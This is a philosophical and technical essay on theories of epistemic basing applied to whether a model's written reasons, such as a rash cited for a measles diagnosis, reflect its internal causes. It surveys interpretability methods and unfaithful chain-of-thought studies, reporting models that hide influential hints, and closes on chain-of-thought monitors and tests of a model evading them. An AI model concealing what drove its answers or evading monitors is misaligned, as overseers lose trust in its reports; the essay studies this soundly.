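Believing that something is a good reason for a belief isn't enough to make it one's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is Ezekiel, who belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells Ezekiel that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his belief that it is raining still isn't based on his belief in God. A model could be in the same position if the hospital wrote in the model's prompt that the hospital's founding date is good evidence for every diagnosis.

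Doxastic theories can also make it too hard to have a reason. Critics' objection to Ye about young children applies here too. A defender could require only some awareness of the connection, which needn't involve a concept of evidence. But this would still rule out unconscious reasons, such as the subliminal messages in Korcz's bar example, since the patrons weren't aware of the messages at all.

*Abstract of Dr. Korcz's Ph.D. Dissertation* proposes that a belief can be based on a reason in two ways. Either the reason causes the belief appropriately, or the person believes that the reason is a good one and this further belief has an appropriate causal history. Children can qualify in the first way, and the lawyer can qualify in the second because he recognizes the proof. Ezekiel doesn't qualify, because his view that his reason is good came from Exidor and not from the beliefs it concerns.

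Critics call this ad hoc, since they expect a single relation to have a single analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that basing a belief on a reason means taking account of the reason's value as evidence, and that people do this both by responding to that value and by reflecting on it. This explains why someone might care about both responding and reflecting, but the two still seem to answer different questions. The hospital needs to know what caused the model's answer if it wants to predict what the model will do when the doctor is wrong.

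Korcz also holds that a cause isn't a reason if the person rejects it. Suppose a model represents the doctor's note as worthless evidence, but the note still influences its answer. On his theory the note isn't an operative reason, although its influence is what the hospital should worry about. His requirement about causal history is also hard for an investigator to check. The activations might show how the model came to regard the rash as good evidence if it did so while processing the prompt, but if training put that view into the weights, its history lies outside the internal computation.

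### Dispositions to give up a belief

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) summarises another approach, on which a belief rests on a reason roughly if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief when she loses the reason. In the original scoring example with b at 1.5, losing only the rash or only the note makes the model less confident but doesn't change its answer. Both are therefore reasons if becoming less confident counts as revising, but neither is if only changing the answer counts.

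*Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001), a dissertation, argues that such an account suits background beliefs, which a person holds without currently thinking about them. On the causal picture, each of these beliefs is a separate state, and some sustain others. The dissertation considers an alternative on which a single state carries all of them and none sustains another. There can still be facts about which beliefs the person would give up if she gave up others. The dissertation ends by keeping a causal theory for active thought and using the alternative for background beliefs.

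This division may suit a neural network, because the same weights could store the model's general information about measles, rashes and much else, without a separate part for each belief. An investigator would then find no standing belief that causes another, but could still ask how the model's answers would change together. The answers' dispositions to change together belong to the internal computation.

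### Standing behind a reason

All these theories treat a person's reasons as facts that exist before anyone asks about them. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, calls this the "Spectatorial Conception" and rejects it. He observes that when someone challenges one of your beliefs, you often consider what supports it and take a stand on it, rather than investigate your own psychology. If you answered, "To the best of my knowledge, my reasons are these," people might well tell you to make up your mind. Leite concludes that in many cases there is no fact about your reasons beforehand, and that sincerely declaring them can make them your reasons, much as declaring an intention can settle what you intend.

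Leite also argues that we couldn't fairly criticise people for their reasons if these were merely causes at work inside them. A hypnotist might perfectly control his victims' beliefs, but that wouldn't make the beliefs his own. Leite thinks that controlling the causal relations among one's own beliefs likewise isn't enough to make those relations one's reasons.

On Leite's view, a person must believe the reason, endorse it as adequate, and be committed to responding if it turns out not to be. These commitments must also help to explain her belief and conduct in everyday psychological terms. Someone who rationalises may sincerely cite considerations that don't explain his belief, and Leite denies that these are his reasons. A person must also be able to express her reason unless something such as exhaustion or repression prevents her, but she needn't have deliberated. For example, a walker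 who sees footprints in the snow and says that someone has been there has already taken on the commitment.

An investigator who applied this to the hospital's model would have to look at what happens after the diagnosis. She would check whether the model cites the rash when a doctor questions it, and whether it withdraws the diagnosis when told that the description belongs to another patient. Suppose two copies of the model compute the same diagnosis in the same way, and a doctor asks only one of them why. If answering made the rash that copy's reason, the other copy might not yet have a definite reason. A record of the diagnosis alone would then omit the reason, though a record of the whole conversation might include it.

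Leite compares these commitments to promises. An actor who says "I promise" on stage promises nothing, so whether someone has promised depends partly on the circumstances. If a model's commitments worked the same way, whether it had committed itself might depend on something outside it, even though its tendency to defend the rash would be internal. Leite doesn't go this far, and he allows that people can justify beliefs in private.

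### A thought that creates the connection

Neta (2015), in *Basing is Conjuring*, agrees that basing involves a kind of commitment, but he starts from the ways someone can lose her justification. Suppose So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and believes it is a Chinese Crested, because she remembers that such dogs usually are. Evidence that the dog is another breed, or that she remembers breeds badly, would undermine her belief. If a statistician instead assures her that her evidence, though all true, doesn't support her conclusion, she has reason to doubt the connection between the two, but no reason to doubt the evidence and no independent reason to think the dog isn't a Chinese Crested. Neta calls this "side defeat".

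Neta argues that neither a belief about support nor a disposition explains side defeat. So-Hyun could learn that her opinions about dogs never respond to evidence. Her belief would then lose its justification, even if she were still justified in thinking that her evidence supports it. She could also be disposed to judge dogs by their looks while justifiably believing that she isn't. Evidence against judging by looks would then seem to her irrelevant to her belief, and Neta thinks it wouldn't defeat that belief.

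On Neta's theory, So-Hyun thinks of the connection between her memory and her belief as justifying the belief, and the connection exists because she thinks of it this way. He compares this to pronouncing a couple husband and wife, which creates the relation it describes. Davidson's nervous climber might also think of the connection between his desire and his letting go as a justification, but his nerves produced that connection, not his thinking of it this way. Neta's *The Basing Relation* (2019) combines this idea with a disposition that the thinker exercises while representing that very exercise as justifying.

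Leite considers it incoherent to base a belief on something while calling it an entirely inadequate reason. Neta allows something close to this. On Neta's view, a man can be angry at his neighbour for reasons he thinks are almost certainly bad, as long as some part of him treats them as justifying his anger.

An investigator would need to find a state that is about the model's own step from the rash to the diagnosis, and that the step depends on. The state T in the formula 2TR + 3N − b influences that step in the right way, but it represents rashes in general as evidence of measles and isn't about this particular inference.

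### The Tortoise's regress

Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, think that most theories of basing fail in one of two ways. Some describe a neutral process, such as causing or sustaining, that needn't involve a mind, so they also fit what the paper calls a "widget", a mechanism that produces a belief without the person appreciating how her reasons bear on it. Other theories add a belief that the reasons support the conclusion, which starts a regress.

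Their example of the first failure is someone who is cold, wants to get warm, and believes that she will find a way. If she usually satisfies such desires, her desire is good evidence for her belief. She may be responding to that evidence or merely thinking wishfully, and the desire could directly cause the belief in both cases. They argue that whether she is responding to the evidence depends on how she treats the desire, and a theory like McCain's leaves this out.

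The regress comes from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. The Tortoise accepts p, and accepts that if p then q, but refuses to conclude q. Achilles adds the premise that if both of these are true, then q must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still refuses to conclude q, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on forever. Similarly, if the rash can cause the diagnosis without being a reason for it, adding a belief that rashes indicate measles may not help, because that belief might merely help to cause the diagnosis, like another part of the widget. If the model must also regard the belief as relevant, it needs a further belief. Leite replied in 2008 that such beliefs are background conditions and not premises, but Miracchi Titus and Carter answer that he still has to explain what these beliefs do. They make the same objection to Neta, whose self-directed representation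 could also be part of a widget.

Carroll's dialogue shows that nobody can reason just by collecting premises, because at some point she has to draw the conclusion. That step may still be mechanical, since a computer applies a rule without first consulting a statement that tells it to. Miracchi Titus and Carter would call such a mechanism a widget, so the dispute is about whether a complicated enough mechanism could amount to appreciating a reason. They accept that minds ultimately depend on physical facts, but deny that those facts must explain what basing is. Moore (2023) likewise argues that basing is a psychological relation between mental states, not a brain process. An investigator who had traced every step from the rash to the answer would still have to show that these steps amounted to such a relation.

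### Using what one thinks in order to know

Miracchi Titus and Carter's solution starts from the view that to believe something is to aim at knowing it. Someone who does this competently shows "proper practical respect" for what knowing it requires. They compare her to the gymnast Simone Biles, who adjusts her balance on a beam without needing a separate thought about what crossing it requires. Because this respect is part of aiming competently, it doesn't require an extra belief and can't start the regress.

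In the simplest case, someone bases one piece of knowledge on another by using what she knows to come to know something new. The account also covers false beliefs, since Ptolemaic astronomers plausibly knew where stars would appear on the basis of a false theory. It extends further to beliefs that fall short of knowledge and to irrational ones. In general, on this account, to base a belief on something is to use what one thinks in aiming to know.

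The theory doesn't say what has to happen in a brain or a computer for someone to use what she thinks, because its proponents treat that as a separate question. An investigator would need another theory to answer it before she could apply this one. The proponents also accept that the further a belief is from knowledge, the less clear it is whether the belief is based on anything. The investigator would also have to decide whether the model was aiming to know what was wrong with the patient, or only to produce text that a doctor would be likely to write.

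The theories would send her looking for quite different things:

| Theory | What she would have to find | Is it inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theories | An actual cause of the answer | Yes, unless the link's history matters |
| Swain | A state that would have caused the answer if the actual causes had been absent | Yes, given a rule for choosing the smallest change |
| Tolliver | A second-order state that represents the reason as evidence | Yes, if its content is fixed internally |
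| Korcz | An actual cause that the model doesn't reject, or a second-order state with the right history | Not always, since training may have produced that state |
| Dispositional accounts | A disposition to revise the answer without the reason | Yes |
| Leite | A practice of answering for the diagnosis | The abilities are, but the commitment may not be |
| Neta | A state that picks out this very inference as justifying and makes it possible | Yes, if its content is fixed internally |
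| Miracchi Titus and Carter | Use of the reason in aiming to know | Only partly |

Knowledge depends partly on the world outside the model, because nobody can know something false. Suppose two internally identical models receive the same prompt. In one case the prompt describes a real patient with measles, and in the other a student invented the patient as an exercise. The models compute the same thing, but only the first can know that its patient has measles. If an operative reason had to be something the model used in knowing its conclusion, only the first model would have one, and the determination claim would be false.

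Miracchi Titus and Carter's general definition avoids this result, since both models could use the rash in aiming to know. But they also define a stricter notion, proper basing, which requires a competence to know. Competences are reliable, and Miracchi Titus and Carter assume that anyone exercising one is in suitable conditions. A model could diagnose measles reliably in one city and unreliably in another, where a different disease causes the same rash. Its weights, activations and answers might be identical in both, so an investigator would have to find out which diseases were circulating to tell whether the model had based its diagnosis properly.

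## What intervening on a network can establish

On a causal theory of basing, the model relied on the rash only if an internal state representing the rash helped cause the diagnosis. Chalmers has proposed "thought logging" as a research goal, which would make such states and their effects easy to look up. A thought logging system would use facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the system's attitudes as they arise. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could list every attitude, because someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q, so he suggests logging only active judgments or the most significant attitudes.

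Reason logging would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to form. For the measles diagnosis, the log might contain the judgments that the patient has a typical measles rash and that the doctor suspects measles, along with the diagnosis itself and a link to it from one or both judgments. A link requires only that one attitude helped cause another, so a log for the man with the tea would also link his belief that he sees Sylvia to his belief that his leg hurts. A log of operative reasons would need a stricter test. Even the causal test requires an investigator to find the states that amount to these attitudes and show that one influenced another.

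### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, to look for a state. For example, they might record one layer's activations on many prompts, some that describe a rash and some that don't. They train the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone, then test it on new prompts. If it does well, the layer contains information about whether the prompt describes a rash.

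A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. If someone changes the 2 to 0 in the scoring formula 2R + 3N − b, the rash no longer affects the diagnosis. But the model still reads the description, and its activations may still differ depending on whether there is a rash, so the probe could work as well as before. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about a model's refusal of harmful requests. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it, since something earlier in the network might affect both the layer and the refusal.

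To find out what the model uses, the investigator has to change something. In ablation, she removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks whether the answer changes. In activation patching, she gives the component the value it has on a different prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the steps with two landmarks:

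1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Patching shows the effect of whatever differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. If the hospital's investigator compares the original prompt with one that omits the rash, the second prompt is also shorter, and she may patch a component that responds to length. A better second prompt would describe a different skin complaint in the same number of words.

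Interventions can help test whether a network uses the information that probes find in it. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. They then changed the activations to encode a white tile on a square instead of a black one, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network had been using the information than the probe results alone.

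An attribution graph maps the contributions of many components to a model's answer to a single prompt. To build one, researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps, made of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then run the prompt, hold fixed which positions the attention steps draw on, and calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer. Finally, they discard the weak contributions, leaving a graph that links the words of the prompt to the answer.

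Such a diagram closely resembles a reason log, but its arrows describe the substitute, which reproduces the model imperfectly. The diagram also leaves out why the attention steps drew on those positions. Researchers therefore test important arrows by changing the features in the original model. The labels also need testing, because they usually come from looking at the texts that activate a feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label can predict when a feature is active even if the feature lacks the causal role the label suggests. Automatically generated labels can even score well on random structure.

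### When a simple model describes a network

Suppose the investigator thinks that the model reached its answer in two steps, first drawing an intermediate conclusion and then using it. Causal abstraction makes this kind of hypothesis precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means working out all the values in order. Let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one. The definition needs two translations. One, τ, takes the values of the variables in L to values of the variables in H, and the other, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

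τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then run the simple model H. In the simplest kind of abstraction, each variable in H corresponds to its own group of neurons, and some neurons may correspond to no variable.

Their example is a network that takes two pairs of inputs, each 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The simple model first works out whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. In the network, two units handle the first pair. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. The two units are therefore equal exactly when the pair matches. Two more units do the same for the second pair. If u is the sum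 of the first two units and v the sum of the other two, the later layers compute |u − v| − 0.99(u + v), and the network answers "yes" if this is 0 or less.

An interchange intervention patches the units for one intermediate conclusion from another input:

| Input | Units for first pair | Units for second pair | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
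| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| First input, with the first pair's units from the second | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |

The simple model predicts the last row. Its value for "the first pair matches" now comes from the second input, and its value for "the second pair matches" still comes from the first. These values agree, so the output is "yes". Both original inputs produced "no", so the patch can't have just carried an answer across. Researchers score a proposed abstraction by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's answer after such swaps matches the simple model's prediction.

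Geiger and colleagues built this network by hand. Networks that learn a task from examples usually spread each piece of information over many neurons. When Geiger and other collaborators studied a network trained on a version of this task, they couldn't match the intermediate conclusions to separate groups of neurons. They could after rotating the space of a layer's activations. They found the rotation with an automatic search that adjusts it until the swaps have the effects the simple model predicts.

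### Many explanations of one small network

A network that passes these tests for one explanation might also pass them for another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking for the first without the second and for the second without the first. A reason log would have different intermediate entries in each case.

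They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave all the right answers when everything else was deleted, and tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

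The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear.

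The circuit counts are less worrying than the 159 matches, because a circuit qualifies if it could do the job alone, and a network with spare parts will have many circuits that could. The matches are harder to dismiss because they passed the causal test. But all of these explanations describe the same function, in which the output depends on both inputs. They differ in the steps between the inputs and the output. The hospital can therefore still find out whether changing the rash changes the answer, but it may not be able to find out whether the model first concluded that the rash was typical of measles. On McCain's theory, such an intermediate conclusion would be the model's direct reason, and the rash itself would not.

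This doesn't refute the determination claim, since an internal duplicate of the network would have exactly the same explanations. There may be no fact about which intermediate steps the network took, and the claim allows for that. If there is one, something other than these tests has to settle it.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

A patch can also change the answer through a route the model never used. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, x and y. When the prompt describes the rash, x is 2, and otherwise it is 0, but no later layer uses x. Later layers do use y, and a higher y makes "measles" more likely, but y is 0 with or without the rash. The component therefore plays no part in how the rash affects the diagnosis.

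An investigator who patches x from the rash prompt into the other one changes (0, 0) to (2, 0), which has no effect. Patching y changes nothing at all. But she might patch along the diagonal, the direction in which x and y increase together. Makelov and colleagues give the general formula for patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1:

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B)v,

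where p_A and p_B are the positions of the two activations along v. Here p_A is √2 and p_B is 0, so the patched activation is (1, 1). Now y is 1, and the model becomes more likely to say "measles". The investigator seems to have found the model's judgment about the rash in a component that had nothing to do with it.

Any search for directions that change the answer could easily find such a diagonal. Makelov and colleagues report finding one in a real language model on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it lay in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that encoded the same information and passed further tests,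 so the method doesn't always mislead.

Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that the component really carries the rash along two directions whose effects normally cancel out, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model would then contain such a pair. One can also check by patching the whole component, which gives (2, 0) and has no effect, whereas neither prompt produces the combination (1, 1).

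Some researchers don't mind the illusion. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others replied to Makelov's criticism that the explanations found by Wu's method still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model's answers. But the hospital wants to know why the model gave its answer, and a pathway that was inactive at the time can't be part of the reason.

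### Causes that a backup hides

Interventions can also miss real causes. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by McGrath and others that when researchers remove a component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive sometimes perform its function. The model's answer then stays the same, so the removed component looks irrelevant.

Suppose that in the measles model a main component M passes on the information about the rash, and a backup K does so only when M does not. With b at 1.5, the score is 2M + 2K + 3N − 1.5. In the actual case M is 1, K is 0 and N is 1, so the score is 3.5. If the investigator removes M, K becomes 1 and the score is still 3.5. If she removes M but keeps K at its actual value of 0, the score falls to 1.5, as it would without the rash. McCain's test for an actual cause gives the right result here because it lets her hold K fixed. But she has to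 know the backup exists, and a large model may have many. This case differs from overdetermination, in which two causes are both at work, because the backup did nothing in the original run.

### A mapping from any network to any algorithm

The rotations that Geiger and his collaborators used are linear, which roughly means they turn the space of activations without bending it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can be produced from every layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, if a layer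 still contains all the information about the input, a complex enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and convert the result into activations that produce the right output.

In addition to its theorem, "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports experiments that include networks unable to do the task. The experiments tested whether language models of several sizes could be mapped to an algorithm for indirect object identification that first works out the order in which the names appear. With a powerful non-linear mapping, even models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These models had learned nothing about names, so the perfect score must have come from the mapping. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

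The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but finding it may be hard. On the task with two pairs of inputs, one of the three algorithms the researchers tried never scored much above 50% with any mapping, and they suspect their non-linear mapping was too small for it. Still, if an investigator can use any mapping, a perfect score is almost no evidence about the network's intermediate steps.

A researcher could allow only linear mappings, but she would then be assuming that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of such a variable in a pretrained language model, although researchers have found one in a small network trained to repeat sequences. The assumption may well be true of most models, but it doesn't follow from causal abstraction itself.

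Geiger and colleagues don't think the theorem makes causal abstraction useless. They are inclined to accept even unrestricted mappings as a minimal sense in which a network "implements" an algorithm, because in principle we could use each mapping to control the network. They want to restrict mappings in order to give good explanations. We usually want to know how a system will behave on inputs we haven't tried, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help. For example, if a child solves the two-pair task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair first, we can expect her to solve it with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. They say linear mappings have already helped researchers predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

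One of their own examples shows why the minimal sense is too weak for basing. A circuit computes whether the first pair matches and stores the result in D1, which nothing reads. Separately, it computes the whole answer from all four inputs in a single step, stores it in D2, and copies D2 to the output. With a suitable mapping, this circuit still implements the two-step algorithm, but "changing" its conclusion about the first pair means rewriting the rule that computes D2. A reason log made with this mapping would list that conclusion as a reason for the answer, even though the conclusion stored in D1 is idle, like the woman's dislike of the man in the party example.

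Predicting behaviour on new inputs is a better standard, and it uses only facts about internal computation. But Geiger and colleagues also say that the right restrictions depend on what we want to explain, and that explaining how a system will adapt requires knowing how it learns. Two investigators with different aims might then produce different logs of the same run. And if the restriction depends on the training method, two networks with identical internal computation could have different logs.

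### Which claims an intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers which things occur together, the middle one what happens when we change something, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Suppose that changing certain activations makes a model refuse more often. This supports the claim that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new attempts to trick the model.

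The hospital's question is on the highest rung because it is about one answer to one prompt. A component that affects diagnoses on average over a thousand prompts may have had no effect on this patient's diagnosis. Joshi and colleagues think that claims on this rung are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for a network in one respect, since anyone with the weights can run the same prompt again with a single activation changed and see the result. But they are right about claims in ordinary language, because a second run shows what would have happened if certain numbers had been different, not that changing those numbers removed only the judgment about the rash.

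If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, she can't find out which of them a feature tracks. The same would happen with hospital records in which every patient with a rash also had a doctor's note. Similarly, if two iron filings look and weigh the same but only one is magnetised, nobody could tell them apart without a magnet.

### Neurons as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes a method that assigns reasons directly to neurons. The paper describes reasons as forces that push towards or away from a proposition and add up when combined. The method starts with a set of situations, such as prompts or labelled images, and treats a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations in each situation.

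She then gives each situation a starting probability, usually the same for all. She multiplies each probability by e raised to the neuron's activation in that situation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Situations in which the neuron is more active thereby become more probable. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition A is

½ log (new odds of A ÷ old odds of A),

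where the odds of A are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A positive strength means that the neuron speaks for A, and a negative one that it speaks against it. For a group of neurons, she adds their vectors first.

They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction from normal. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from recognising it. Making the network classify an image as a particular wrong digit was harder and worked about 60% of the time for most digits. They also tested a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten values in its last layer turned 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers into "negative",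 and a similar change reversed 98.6% of its correct "negative" answers.

These results show that the chosen neurons matter, but the changes were large. Making equally large changes to other neurons would help show how much the choice of neurons contributed. Also, the last layer comes just before the answer, so neurons there may encode the verdict rather than the reasons for it.

The definition of strength contains no intervention. It measures how a neuron's activity varies with a proposition across the chosen situations, and so it can change when they do. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 2 when the doctor's note is present and 0 when it is absent, whatever the rash:

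| Prompts in the set | Strength for "there is a rash" | Strength for "there is a note" |
|---|---|---|
| One with both, one with the rash only, one with the note only, one with neither | 0 | 1 |
| Two with both, two with neither | 1 | 1 |

In the second set, the neuron's activity is as strong evidence of the rash as of the note, although the neuron responds only to the note. Hospital records would tend to resemble this second row of the table, since doctors write such notes when they see a rash. Hornischer and Leitgeb compared images the network had seen in training with images it hadn't. The strengths were higher for the training images, but the overall pattern was the same. This offers only limited reassurance, because both sets of images came from the same collection and probably had much the same correlations.

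The strengths are therefore closer to what a probe measures. They show which propositions someone could infer from a neuron's activity, but the interventions are needed to show whether the network relies on that activity.

### From an effect to a reason

Suppose the hospital's investigator avoids all these mistakes. She compares prompts that differ only in the rash, finds a state with a simple linear mapping, checks that the whole component matters, and holds any backups fixed. Replacing the state lowers the probability of "measles" for this patient, and does so again with new descriptions. She then has good evidence that the state was an actual cause of the diagnosis. If the effect is reliable, it also reflects a stable disposition, which is most of what Turri requires. To test Ye's condition, she would need a second intervention, on whatever state might represent rashes as evidence of measles.

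She would still be assuming that the state is about the rash. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit had changed something like a belief. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit may have changed a link between words more than a view about where the tower is. Likewise, a state that seems to represent the rash could be a response to the words doctors use when they suspect measles, and she would notice only if some of her prompts included one without the other.

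Her results also would not rule out a deviant connection. In the model with the corrupted link from wilted lettuce to a Patriots win, even under a simple mapping, replacing the lettuce state would change the football prediction every time. The theories of basing would still disagree about whether the lettuce was a reason.

Ruling out a reason requires less theory than establishing one. Suppose the model's explanation includes the rash as a reason, but no change to the rash, or to any state that carries information about it, affects the probability of "measles", even with the backups held fixed. Then the rash wasn't an operative reason on any theory that requires reasons to be causes, and the hospital could reject the explanation without deciding between McCain, Turri and Ye.

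## Experiments comparing stated reasons with internal causes

If a model's written reason for diagnosing measles is the rash, the hospital can check whether the diagnosis depended on it. Researchers have run many experiments like this, comparing what a model's answer depended on with the reasons it wrote down.

### Hints that change the answer

Much of this research uses a design from Turpin and colleagues' 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. According to Mirtaheri and Belkin's 2026 paper *Catching rationalization in the act*, the early studies found models arguing for a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint.

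In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them.

In the hospital's prompt, the doctor's note is the hint. If the model says "measles" only when the note is present, the note is a cause of the answer, but it could have affected the answer in two ways. The model may have settled on the doctor's diagnosis at once and then written an argument about the rash that had no effect on the answer. Or the note may have led the model to write that argument, and the model then computed its answer from it. On McCain's theory, the written argument would be the direct reason in the second case. The note would only explain why the model wrote it, much as Chet's bias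 affected how he read the applicant's file. In that case, the chain of thought would accurately state the operative reason but leave out a bias.

Researchers can distinguish these routes by changing the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes, but not by just reading the chain of thought. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite several studies that do this, as well as research on multi-step arithmetic suggesting that models sometimes do form their answers as they write, so the written argument can affect the answer.

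### Detecting the influence of a hint in the activations

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether a model's activations reveal the influence of a hint that its chain of thought doesn't mention. They gave three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. In some hints, they told the model that an expert had chosen a certain option. In others, they put the option in a formatting tag or made it look as though the model had already given that answer. The fake earlier answer changed the models' answers most often.

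They labelled each response by comparing it with the model's answer to the plain question:

| Answer without a hint | Answer with a hint towards B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

For the expert and tag hints, the researchers discarded responses whose chains of thought contained words such as "hint" or "expert". They then trained probes to tell motivated responses from aligned ones. Probes on activations at the end of the chain of thought did better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole text and judged whether the hint had made the difference. Probes on activations from before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

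In a harder test, the early probes also had to distinguish motivated responses from resistant ones. They had a 65% to 82% chance of ranking a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison with GPT-5-nano somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples but gave GPT-5-nano only instructions. A larger model might also have detected more in the text.

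The labels don't quite separate responses that relied on a hint from those that didn't, because an aligned response may have relied on the hint, as a motivated one did. In the scoring example with b at 1.5, the rash alone is enough for the diagnosis, so Mirtaheri and Belkin's method would label the response to both cues "aligned", although the note contributed more to the score than the rash did.

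It is also unclear what the probes detect. They might respond to a mismatch between the hinted option and the one the model would otherwise prefer. Such a mismatch would predict a change of answer without showing how the change happens. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that researchers still need to identify which features the probes use and whether those features help cause the behaviour.

In a related experiment, they trained probes to recover which option the hint favoured. In one of Qwen's middle layers, on general-knowledge questions with an expert hint, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain of thought, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. That would fit the idea that the written argument didn't affect the answer. But the probes could generally also recover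 the hint accurately when the model didn't follow it, so the late rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model used the hint.

An investigator with the weights could check whether a known hint mattered by deleting it and running the model again, so she wouldn't need a probe for that. A probe would be more useful if she didn't know which part of a prompt to suspect. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained theirs on hints they had inserted themselves, and they say researchers still need to test the method on subtler influences.

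### Monitoring the chain of thought

AI companies also read chains of thought, usually with another model, to catch misbehaviour. This has become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, according to a passage of the card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI ran some tests without interfering and others in which it tried to get the model to evade its monitors.

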